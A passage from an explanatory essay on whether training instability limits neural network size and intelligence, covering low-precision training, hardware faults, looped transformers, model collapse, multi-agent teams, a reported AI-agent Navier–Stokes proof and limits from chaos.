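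Engineers can mix the numbers in a block before rounding, which spreads an extreme value over all of them. They can also round up or down at random, which replaces a consistent error with independent errors that mostly cancel. If 0.3 becomes 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, a thousand changes of 0.3 add up to about 300, with a typical error of 14. Ordinary rounding would turn all of them into 0.

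Training at low precision can become unstable without safeguards. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared seven runs of a model with 8 billion parameters. Six trained smoothly, but the loss spiked repeatedly in the seventh, which used 4-bit numbers in every eligible layer without the mixing step. *InfiX-V1* (2026) also traced most of its loss spikes to low precision and extreme values. After the team increased the precision of sensitive calculations and limited the extreme values, they never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

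NVIDIA trained a model with 550 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, mostly using 4-bit numbers. To estimate the effect of rounding, its engineers continued training from three checkpoints with 16-bit numbers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the loss was on average less than 0.4% higher with 4-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, a smaller gap than in the company's smaller models. This counts against premise 3, because rounding raised the loss less in the larger network. The comparison may understate the effect, though, because the 16-bit runs started from weights already trained with 4-bit numbers. Late in training, the loss began to diverge, and switching to 16 bits did not fix it, so rounding was probably not the cause.

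A lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching a related model to higher precision near the end of training lowered its loss but produced no lasting improvement on any test.

### Faulty hardware

Some faulty chips give wrong answers without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two reports of how often it happens. Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days while training a model on about 16,000 chips, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. At Meta's rate per chip, a cluster of 160,000 chips would have about one such interruption a day. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) explains that hardware errors become more likely as the number of components grows.

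Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained identical models on each faulty machine and a healthy one. On the worst machine, the error in the gradient was at most about 5% of the gradient's size. During initial training, models on the faulty machines had almost the same loss as those on the healthy one, but their weights gradually drifted away from the healthy machine's. When the team trained already trained models further, some faulty machines caused loss spikes, and a few of these ruined the weights completely.

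In a large cluster, averaging dilutes small errors. If a thousand machines contribute equally to each update and one has a 5% error, the average is off by roughly 0.005%. But an enormous error can still be large after averaging. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites a warning from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that a single corrupted gradient can contaminate the update on every machine.

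Failures that engineers notice cost time, because training has to restart from the last checkpoint. Suppose saving a checkpoint takes time d, and failures come after an average time M. If the system saves once every T, saving takes a fraction d/T of the time, and failures waste about T/(2M). The best choice of T is √(2dM), which brings the total loss to

√(2d/M)

If saving takes one minute, the losses are:

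| Average time between failures | Best time between checkpoints | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 110 minutes | 1.8% |
| 10 hours | 35 minutes | 5.8% |
| 1 hour | 11 minutes | 18% |

A cluster with ten times as many machines fails ten times as often, so the share of time lost roughly triples. Premise 4 requires this kind of rising loss. But if the time between failures drops from 10 hours to 1 hour, the larger cluster still does 8.7 times as much useful work. Saving the model faster reduces the loss. The K2 Team's machines each save part of the model at the same time, so a larger cluster need not take longer to save a larger model.

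### Whether instability has stopped a larger model

Engineers eventually completed all the large training runs in these reports, including models with 375 billion, 550 billion, 1.04 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters, though some runs were interrupted many times. Instability has still held back particular designs. *DeepSeek-V4* describes unrestricted hyper-connections as frequently unstable when stacked in many layers, which made them hard to use in larger models. Engineers changed the connections rather than make the model smaller.

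There's also little sign that the work needed to prevent instability grows faster than the models do. Most known measures add a small percentage to the computation, and for some that percentage should fall as networks get wider. For example, the computation for mixing parallel streams grows in proportion to a network's width, while a layer's main calculations grow roughly with the square of the width. But developers seldom report how much computation a measure adds at several model sizes, and their figures usually leave out the engineers' time and the experiments needed to find a remedy. The rise in sensitivity that Wortsman and colleagues measured suggests that larger models need more careful tuning, even if the final run takes little more computation.

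The published evidence almost certainly makes training look smoother than it is. Companies have little reason to announce failed runs, and those with the most capable models publish few details about training, so failures could be common without appearing in published reports. Reports of successful runs can also omit most of the instability. In the first phase of training the K2 Team's largest model, 69% of spikes occurred in parts of training that the team later discarded, so a graph of the final model's history would leave them out.

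Unreported failures make it hard to estimate how often instability occurs or what it costs. A finished model with 1.6 trillion parameters still proves that a network of that kind and size can be trained, but not that an equally large network could be trained if it used all its parameters at once. DeepSeek's model and Kimi K2 each use only about 3% of their parameters for any one token. PaLM uses all of its parameters for every token, but it has only 540 billion.

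## Artificial systems that feed on their own output

A standard transformer, the design behind most large language models, has no feedback loop while it processes a single token. The argument about unstable feedback therefore applies more directly to systems that reuse their own states or outputs. Some newer language models run the same layers several times before producing a token, and developers also train models on text generated by other models.

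### Running the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer repeatedly applies one block of layers to its own output. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Its first layers turn the text into a set of numbers, e. The loop starts from a random state and updates it on every pass, using the previous state and e. After the last pass, the final layers turn the state into a prediction. Huginn has eight layers, four of them in the loop, so 32 passes give it an effective depth of 132 layers.

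Many looped models follow a rule of this form:

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + R(h(t), e)

Here h is the state, A sets how much of it carries over, B sets how strongly the input enters again, and R is the change that the layers compute. If h were a single number and R were constant, this would be the one-unit loop with a gain of A. But R depends on h, so a small disturbance near a settled state grows or shrinks by a factor of A plus the slope of R, as Buehlmaier (2026) explains in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*.

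If each pass through the loop multiplies the state's distance from an end point by more than 1, the state moves away from that point and may grow without limit. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that if this factor, the loop's gain, is below 1 everywhere, the state converges to the same end point wherever it starts. A loop that received the text only at the start would then give the same answer to every text, so designers supply the text again on each pass. In tests on chess, sudoku and a simple adding task, *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) found that loops settled most usefully when they also normalised their output.

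Two training runs failed before Geiping and colleagues produced Huginn. In the first, each pass made the states of different tokens more alike, until every token had the same state. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, so it predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one. For the third run, the team normalised signals before and after each part of a layer and used a learning rate ten times lower than in the first. Training then continued for about 750 billion tokens without notable loss spikes.

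### Keeping the loop's gain below 1

Other teams had trouble with explosion. Zhu, Wang and colleagues began training their Ouro models with eight passes but reduced the number to four because the loss spiked (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) found that signals in an ordinary looped model grew more when it made more passes.

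Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced the explosions to A. In runs that failed, training had pushed its largest eigenvalue to 1 or above, while in successful runs it stayed below 1. Their model, Parcae, calculates each entry of A as

A = exp(−Δ·exp(a))

where training adjusts a, and Δ is a positive step size. Whatever value a takes, A stays between 0 and 1. If Δ is 1, for example, A is 0.37 when a is 0 and 0.95 when a is −3. The team tried five learning rates. An ordinary looped model trained successfully only at the lowest, a version with extra normalisation at the two lowest, and Parcae at all five.

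The formula comes from state-space models, which read a text one position at a time and update a state according to

x(t) = A·x(t−1) + B·u(t)

where u(t) is the current input. As *Provable Benefits of Complex Parameterizations for Structured State Space Models* (2024) explains, designers usually make A diagonal and stable, so each number in the state is a separate one-unit loop with a gain below 1. In Mamba, a widely used state-space model, the step size changes from token to token, according to the equations in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024). With a decay rate of 1, a step size of 0.01 gives a gain of 0.99 and keeps the state, while a step size of 3 gives a gain of 0.05 and nearly clears it. *MaRK* (2026) lets the context adjust the decay as well, and proves that every gain stays below 1 within the permitted range. Stable state-space models still lose old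 information, like other stable recurrent networks, so some designs place their gains very close to 1.

The same constraint guarantees less in a looped transformer, because R also feeds the state back. Normalisation limits the size of R, so the state can't grow forever if A is below 1, but it can still never settle. Buehlmaier measured how far the largest eigenvalue of the whole loop was from 1. With A at 0.9, this margin was roughly proportional to the network's width to the power −2/3, so a network eight times as wide had about a quarter of the margin. Premise 2 predicts this kind of trend, though these networks had random weights and a width of at most 256.

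Parcae itself failed at first when the team made it larger. Models with 140 to 770 million parameters trained smoothly, while one with 1.3 billion became unstable after about 150,000 steps. Its A was still in the stable range, but a layer before the loop had started to produce extremely large signals, which entered the loop through B. Normalising these signals solved the problem.

Another remedy is to make each pass change the state less. In *Looping Beyond Twice*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) divided each layer's contribution by the number of passes, among other adjustments, and supplied the input again on every pass. Their models could then use 9 to 12 passes, whereas earlier looped mixture-of-experts models typically used two. Both measures were necessary, and leaving out the repeated input in a model with nine passes raised perplexity from 18.6 to 26.1.

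### Whether more passes keep improving results

Running a trained model for more passes usually helps only up to about the number used in training. The Ouro models finished training with four passes. The table gives the scores that Zhu and colleagues measured for a 1.4-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and for a 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

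| Passes | MMLU | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 50.3 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 24.3 |

Huginn was trained with a random number of passes, averaging about 32, and its performance levels off instead. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 58.5% with 8 passes, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32, according to *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026). Going from 16 to 32 passes added half a percentage point and nearly halved the model's speed. Harder tasks benefit from more passes. On a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn scored zero with one pass and about 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers.

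Extra passes seem to do harm only if the network's state fails to settle. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to solve sudoku puzzles in 16 passes, with a penalty for changing the state on the last pass. With this penalty, the most persistent disturbances to the state shrank by about 6% per pass. On puzzles harder than any in training, accuracy rose from 19% after 16 passes to 34% with more. Without the penalty, disturbances grew by about 10% per pass and accuracy fell to 3%.

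But a network can settle on a wrong answer. One of their networks settled faster than any other and solved no puzzles, because the team had removed the connections that let it compare rows, columns and boxes. They also found that Huginn's state doesn't settle. Further training stopped extra passes from spoiling its answers on a digit-copying task, but didn't make those passes useful.

Training a model with more passes can raise the level at which it stops improving. Prairie and colleagues compared 140-million-parameter models trained with the same amount of computation. As they increased that amount 64-fold, the best number of passes rose from 2 to 10. At the largest amount, the looped model scored 16.2 on a collection of tests, compared with 15.0 for one without a loop. At the second-smallest amount, the looped model scored lower, at 9.0 against 10.5. In a separate study by He and colleagues,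 a 700-million-parameter model did best with five passes when computation was roughly equal.

Looping adds depth without adding parameters, which counts partly against premise 1. Parcae with 770 million parameters scored 25.1, nearly matching the 25.5 of an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion, although it needed more computation per parameter. But extra passes through the loop can't replace every benefit of size. Zhu and colleagues found that models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter with or without a loop. Le and colleagues cite a comparison in which 12 layers used twice beat 24 separate layers on mathematics, by 34.3 to 29.3, but were worse at predicting text.

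### Training on a model's own output

A much slower loop forms when developers train a model on text from an earlier model, then use the new model's text to train the next. Errors can build up from one generation of models to the next, a problem known as model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues described it in "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (*Nature*, 2024). "A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse" (2025) cites their work as evidence that such models perform worse and drift from the real data.

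*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies a closed version of this loop, in which each model learns only from the output of the one before. The simplest case is a model that learns a bell curve by copying the average and variance of n examples. A sample's variance is slightly too small on average, so each generation multiplies the expected variance by

1 − 1/n

With 100 examples per generation, the expected variance falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations and to less than 1% after 500. The average of the curve also wanders, because each model inherits the previous one's error and adds its own, with no outside reference to correct it.

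When models train on their own output, rare content disappears first. If something makes up 1% of the data, a sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of missing it. A later model trained only on a sample that missed it cannot recover it. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes the same loss of rare content in language and image models.

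### Keeping the original data

In the closed loop, errors have a gain of 1. If a fraction f of each new training set is fresh real data, only 1−f of the previous error carries over, so the gain is below 1 and the error levels off. Keeping all the old data works even better. The next table shows the error variance of the learned average, as a multiple of that for the first model, which was trained only on real data. For simplicity, the calculation keeps the spread of the data constant.

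| Training data for each new model | 10th model | 100th model | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 10 | 100 | none |
| 10% fresh real data, 90% previous output | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Original data plus the output of every model so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The limit of 5.3 is the variance the one-unit loop settles to at a gain of 0.9. In the last row, the newest output makes up only 1/k of the data for the kth model and adds 1/k² to the variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

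This supports the conclusion of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) that collapse doesn't occur if generated data accumulates alongside real data instead of replacing it. The paper suggests that the danger may be less serious than earlier work implied. But models that avoid collapse don't necessarily improve. In the example, the hundredth model learns from a hundred times as much data as the first and is still less accurate, because the extra data contains no new information about the world. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise reports that models trained on accumulated data end up worse than models trained only on real data.

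Newer work also changes how models learn from generated text. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tested a modified measure of training error on versions of two open language models, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Each generation of a model learned from one new portion of real text and from model-written versions of the earlier portions. The modified measure reduced collapse without making training worse overall.

### Filtering and outside checks

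Developers can also check generated data before using it. A check that accepts a fraction *a* of the right answers and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by *a*/*b*. If a model is right 80% of the time, that ratio starts at 4. A check that accepts 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones raises it to 76, so 98.7% of the accepted answers are right. The next model can then learn from better answers than the previous one usually gave.

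The correction comes from information the model lacks, such as the result of running a program or a person's knowledge of the subject. If a model checks its own answer with the same misconception that produced it, a/b may be only 1, in which case the filter corrects nothing.

A filter can also create a new kind of drift. Suppose 10% of a model's correct answers take an unusual approach, and reviewers accept half of these but 95% of the conventional ones. If each new model learns only from the previous model's accepted answers, the unusual share falls to 5.5% after one generation and about 0.4% after five. Accuracy could rise while the model loses methods it might need for a harder problem. Keeping some of the original data would slow this loss.

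### Which loops need damping, and what it costs

Looped models give premise 2 some support, because several problems appeared only as the models grew. Geiping and colleagues found that almost any kind of normalisation worked in small models, but the large one needed a particular arrangement. Parcae's late explosion also happened only at the largest size. But the number of passes matters too, and it can increase without adding units. Huginn is the largest of these looped models, so they provide no evidence about whether a loop with a trillion parameters would need much stronger damping.

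Preventing explosion has so far caused little loss of capability, and Parcae did better than looped models without its constraint. Forcing a loop to settle completely can cause a much larger loss. *Countercurrent Multiplier Networks* (2026) compared a small network that had to converge with a version that didn't. The restricted network explained 70% of the variation in the test data, and the other explained 91%. Training had also raised the restricted network's gain from 0.88 to 0.98, close to the limit. Disturbances fade slowly at such a high gain, so the network needed hundreds of passes to reach its best result.

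Some useful computations happen before a loop settles. One of Buehlmaier's networks learned to copy information across several passes, but it gave the right answer only within a few passes of the number used in training, and it had lost the answer by the time its state settled. For a task like this, stopping the loop at the right moment is better than making it converge.

A model trained on its own output needs correction whatever its size, because even a perfect learner can't recover an example missing from its training data. In history, medicine and other subjects where a computer can't test the answers, engineers have to keep collecting real data or pay people to check the output.

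## Whether a limit on one network would limit intelligence

Even if instability stopped networks from growing, developers could still increase intelligence by improving a network without making it larger, which would count against premise 1. They could also connect many networks that are each small enough to be stable, which would count against premise 5.

### Capability without size

Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored about 69% on the knowledge test MMLU in 2022. Three years later, an Ouro model with 1.4 billion parameters, less than 0.3% as many, scored 67.5% using four passes through its loop. Even counting all four passes, it did about a hundredth as much calculation per token. The comparison may exaggerate the progress, because the test questions have been public since 2020 and could have appeared in Ouro's training text. Ouro also learned from about ten times as much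 text, which made up for some of the difference in size.

Longer reasoning can also make up for size, as it did when models had to add long lists of numbers. Tools can too, without any change to the brain. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram points out in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) that people could fly helicopters but never managed to control quadcopters, which have four rotors, until digital flight controllers did most of the work.

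A defender of premise 1 could reply that better methods usually help large networks too. Size still matters among networks built in the same way, as the K2 Team's test scores showed. It matters most for stored knowledge. At about 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.4 billion parameters can hold roughly 350 megabytes of facts, however well its developers train it, though it can look up the rest with a search tool.

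This reply greatly weakens premise 1. Even if network size were limited, capability could keep rising until developers ran out of improvements at that size, and nobody knows how far away that point is.

### Strong links inside, weak links between

The economist Herbert Simon described a way to build large systems from small ones. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if the links inside each part are strong and the links between parts are weak but not negligible. One of his examples, which Psych Safety summarises under the same title, is heat flowing between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building.

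Suppose temperature differences within a room halve every five minutes, while differences between rooms halve every five hours. After an hour, the differences within each room have almost vanished, but those between rooms are still at 87% of their original size. The rooms barely affect one another over a few minutes, and over a day they affect one another only through their average temperatures.

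Now imagine a thousand neural networks, each close to the largest size at which it is stable, exchanging short messages. They can't be exactly at the limit, because then any feedback between them could make the whole group unstable. Suppose each behaves like a one-unit loop with a gain of 0.95, and each receives signals of strength w from k others. If all the signals reinforce one another, the group is stable when

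0.95 + kw < 1

If the signals have random signs, they partly cancel, and √k replaces k, as in May's criterion.

| Partners per network | Strongest stable link, all reinforcing | Strongest stable link, random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| 999 | 0.00005 | 0.0016 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of networks, so if each network has ten partners, a million networks could use links as strong as a thousand could. Links with matching negative feedback could be even stronger, as in the stable modules of Kozachkov and colleagues.

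But a short message can be a strong signal. A single sentence saying that a key assumption is false could change everything the receiving network does next. False messages could also spread. Suppose a network sends a false claim to ten partners, and each partner accepts it with probability a and, if it does, sends it to ten more. Each network that accepts the claim then leads an average of 10a others to accept it. If a is 5%, an average of two networks end up holding the false claim, including the first. If a is 9%, the average is ten. Above 10%, the claim can spread through the whole group.

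A group of networks can therefore still become unstable if they accept each other's messages too readily, just as a single network can if its connections are too strong. Checking messages before accepting them lowers a, but takes time that the networks could have spent on the problem.

### Thoughts that may need one mind

A group could also fail because no member knows enough. Wolfram argues that a brain has a single thread of experience because it turns a huge amount of input into a single stream of decisions. A group has many threads, connected by language. Every brain has different patterns of activity, so it has to put its thoughts into words before another brain can use them, and some detail gets lost.

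This may matter most for what Wolfram calls "grand analogies", such as applying an idea from relativity to biological evolution. If one network has learned only physics and another only biology, neither may find the connection, and neither can identify which of its ideas the other needs. A larger network that had learned both subjects might find it immediately. This is probably the best argument for premise 5, but it depends on how much knowledge one network has to hold. Today's language models already have some knowledge of nearly every academic subject, so a group of them doesn't have to divide knowledge as strictly as human specialists do.

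Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a group of a thousand connected networks is more intelligent than any one of them if it can achieve goals in more environments. The group doesn't need a single thread of experience or anything like a mind of its own.

### Teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team to find out when teams help. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. In an independent team, agents worked alone and the system simply combined their results. In a decentralised team, agents debated with one another. A centralised team had a coordinator that assigned and checked work, and a hybrid team had both a coordinator and direct messages between agents.

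| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Average turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent, a ratio of about 1.2, so an error amplification of 17.2 doesn't mean that they failed 17 times as often. The figures in the last column are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of the extra computation that coordination failures caused.

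A calculation confirms that 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. The teams in the main experiments had at most four agents. Even if one uncorrected error spoils the result, a team of n agents with independent errors fails at most n times as often as one agent, as *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) notes. If each agent had a 5% error rate, a team of four would fail 18.5% of the time, or 3.7 times as often as one agent. If a coordinator caught three-quarters of the errors, the team would fail 4.9% of the time, about as often as a single agent.

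Error amplification also had no clear effect on success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the teams. The type of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and centralised teams 63.1%, because agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which succeeded 56.8% of the time, and independent teams succeeded only 17.0% of the time. One agent could make an item in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent.

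Extra communication channels caused their own problems. Agents misread messages, took on conflicting tasks or lost track of shared information in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven and got worse with more. A team, like a network, can therefore have a size beyond which it performs worse.

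However, Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement roughly the same total budget for reasoning, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each agent in a larger team had less. Their experiments therefore test whether dividing a fixed budget among more agents helps, while the argument about intelligence concerns adding both networks and the computing power to run them. The researchers conclude that each agent has too little left for reasoning beyond three or four agents, but they specify that this applies to fixed budgets.

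### Whether coordination costs outgrow the team

Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. Their curve comes from very small teams. A theoretical argument by Anand (2025), in *Coordination Requires Simplification*, is meant to apply at any size. It holds that N agents with different aims can reach agreement only by exchanging at least

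N(N−1)/2 × d(d+3)/2 × log₂(1/ε)

bits of information, where d is the number of objectives and ε is the precision of the agreement. (The full formula also has a term for describing each agent's model of the world, which grows only in proportion to N.) With two objectives and a precision of 1%, each pair has to exchange about 33 bits. Ten agents need about 1,500 bits in total and a thousand need about 17 million, so a hundred times as many agents need about 11,000 times as much communication.

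The square of N comes from assuming that every pair of agents must compare aims. Anand shows that they don't have to if agents form groups and each group deals with the others as a unit. With the best group size, communication grows as N^(4/3). For 10,000 agents, this gives about 464 groups of 21 or 22, and about 240 times fewer exchanges than if every pair communicated. With many levels of groups, communication grows only in proportion to N, provided each level passes on an accurate summary.

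Anand argues that perfect summaries are impossible, citing Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can combine people's preferences while meeting a few reasonable conditions. But Arrow's theorem is about conflicting preferences. Networks with the same goal may disagree about facts or methods, and they can settle many of these disagreements with evidence instead of a vote. They may not need to agree at all if one finds an answer the others can check.

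The theory is also hard to refute. Wikipedia seems to be a counterexample, with about 40,000 active editors maintaining some 7 million articles, but Anand counts it as support because the editors spend hours each week on the work and still have a backlog. By that standard, nearly any successful organisation would support the theory, because coordination always takes some effort. The claim that this effort grows faster than the team is plausible for groups in which everyone has to agree with everyone else. It is unproven as a general limit on connected networks, and Anand accepts that systems that survive have probably found ways to avoid some of this effort.

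### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, a much larger team solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smooth flow to develop infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the project began. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and to verify it.

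The team was organised roughly as Simon would have recommended. Agents could send messages only within their own group. People occasionally used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and shared them with the others. During the work on Navier–Stokes, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly 48,000 tokens for every message they sent. They seem to have done most of their work separately, although a few messages could have had a large influence.

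Anand's formula gives about 1.7 billion bits of communication for 10,000 agents with two objectives, even if every pair has to communicate. That is only one bit for every 80 tokens these agents wrote. The communication required can therefore grow with the square of the team's size and still be small for a team of thousands. With a hundred objectives, it would be about 13 bits per token, close to the most that a token can carry.

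This one success shows that very large teams can be useful despite the work of coordinating them, and that errors need not overwhelm such a team before it reaches a correct result. Lean verified the proof only at the end, so the agents had to control their mistakes by other means for 88 hours.

The Navier–Stokes result doesn't show how much the size of the team contributed, because OpenAI reports no attempt on the same problem with fewer agents. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, a hundred would have needed about a year to do the same amount of work, though they might have wasted less of it. Nearly a hundred agents had already solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. The Navier–Stokes agents started with that solution and switched partway through to a version of their model that had been trained further, so both better training and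 the number of agents helped.

People also made important choices. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. After hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, OpenAI started agents on every open one and a few other problems, then moved them to Navier–Stokes because it looked the most promising. The rumours concerned work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) covers the dispute that followed. OpenAI denies using their work but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to train its models.

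Proving a theorem is also unusually well suited to a large team, because one correct proof is enough and a computer can check it. If a hundred groups each had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded, and the failed attempts would do no harm. Being able to check partial results helps even more. *The Architecture of Complexity* gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who can test only complete combinations needs 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the average falls to about 500.

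Many important tasks offer no quick way to check whether a solution works. A team designing a school system might need years to find out whether its plan worked, and producing a thousand plans would help little if nobody could tell which was best. Large teams may therefore extend intelligence much further in mathematics and programming, where solutions are often easier to check, than in politics or education.

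### Limits set by an unpredictable world

Some limits would apply to a perfectly stable mind of any size. No measurement is perfectly precise, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, small uncertainties grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains that simulations of the atmosphere could predict the weather for about ten days, after which they did worse than historical averages for the place and season.

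If an uncertainty starts at size u and doubles every day, it reaches size U after

log₂(U/u)

days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds only ten days to the forecast, and a million times more precisely adds only twenty. A larger brain can make better use of the measurements, but it can't recover information they never contained. The growth is the same as in a one-unit loop with a gain of 2, except that the loop is in the world and not in the brain.

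Heninger and Johnson don't conclude that intelligence is useless in a chaotic world. The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, so we can know that January will be colder than July without knowing the weather on any particular day. A more intelligent system might also find patterns that people have missed. And it doesn't always need a long forecast. A pilot can't predict every gust of wind but can correct for each one as it comes.

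Wolfram describes a limit that would remain even if measurements were perfect. For many processes, the only general way to find out what will happen is to work through every step. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. Science makes progress by finding exceptions, or "pockets of reducibility", where a shortcut gives the answer. For example, we can use the formula for a planet's orbit to find its position next year without calculating its position on each day in between.

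According to Wolfram, a larger brain could hold more of these shortcuts in mind at once. It might use far more than the roughly 30,000 common words in a human language, understand more deeply nested sentences and control machines with more moving parts. It would probably also take longer to make decisions. But there are infinitely many shortcuts, so no finite brain could know them all.

The essay is mostly informed speculation, based on differences between animals and on the abilities that artificial networks have gained as they grew. It contains no argument about stability and doesn't give a size at which improvement stops. If Wolfram is right, intelligence has no natural maximum, but even a much larger mind would often have to wait and see what happens, as we do.
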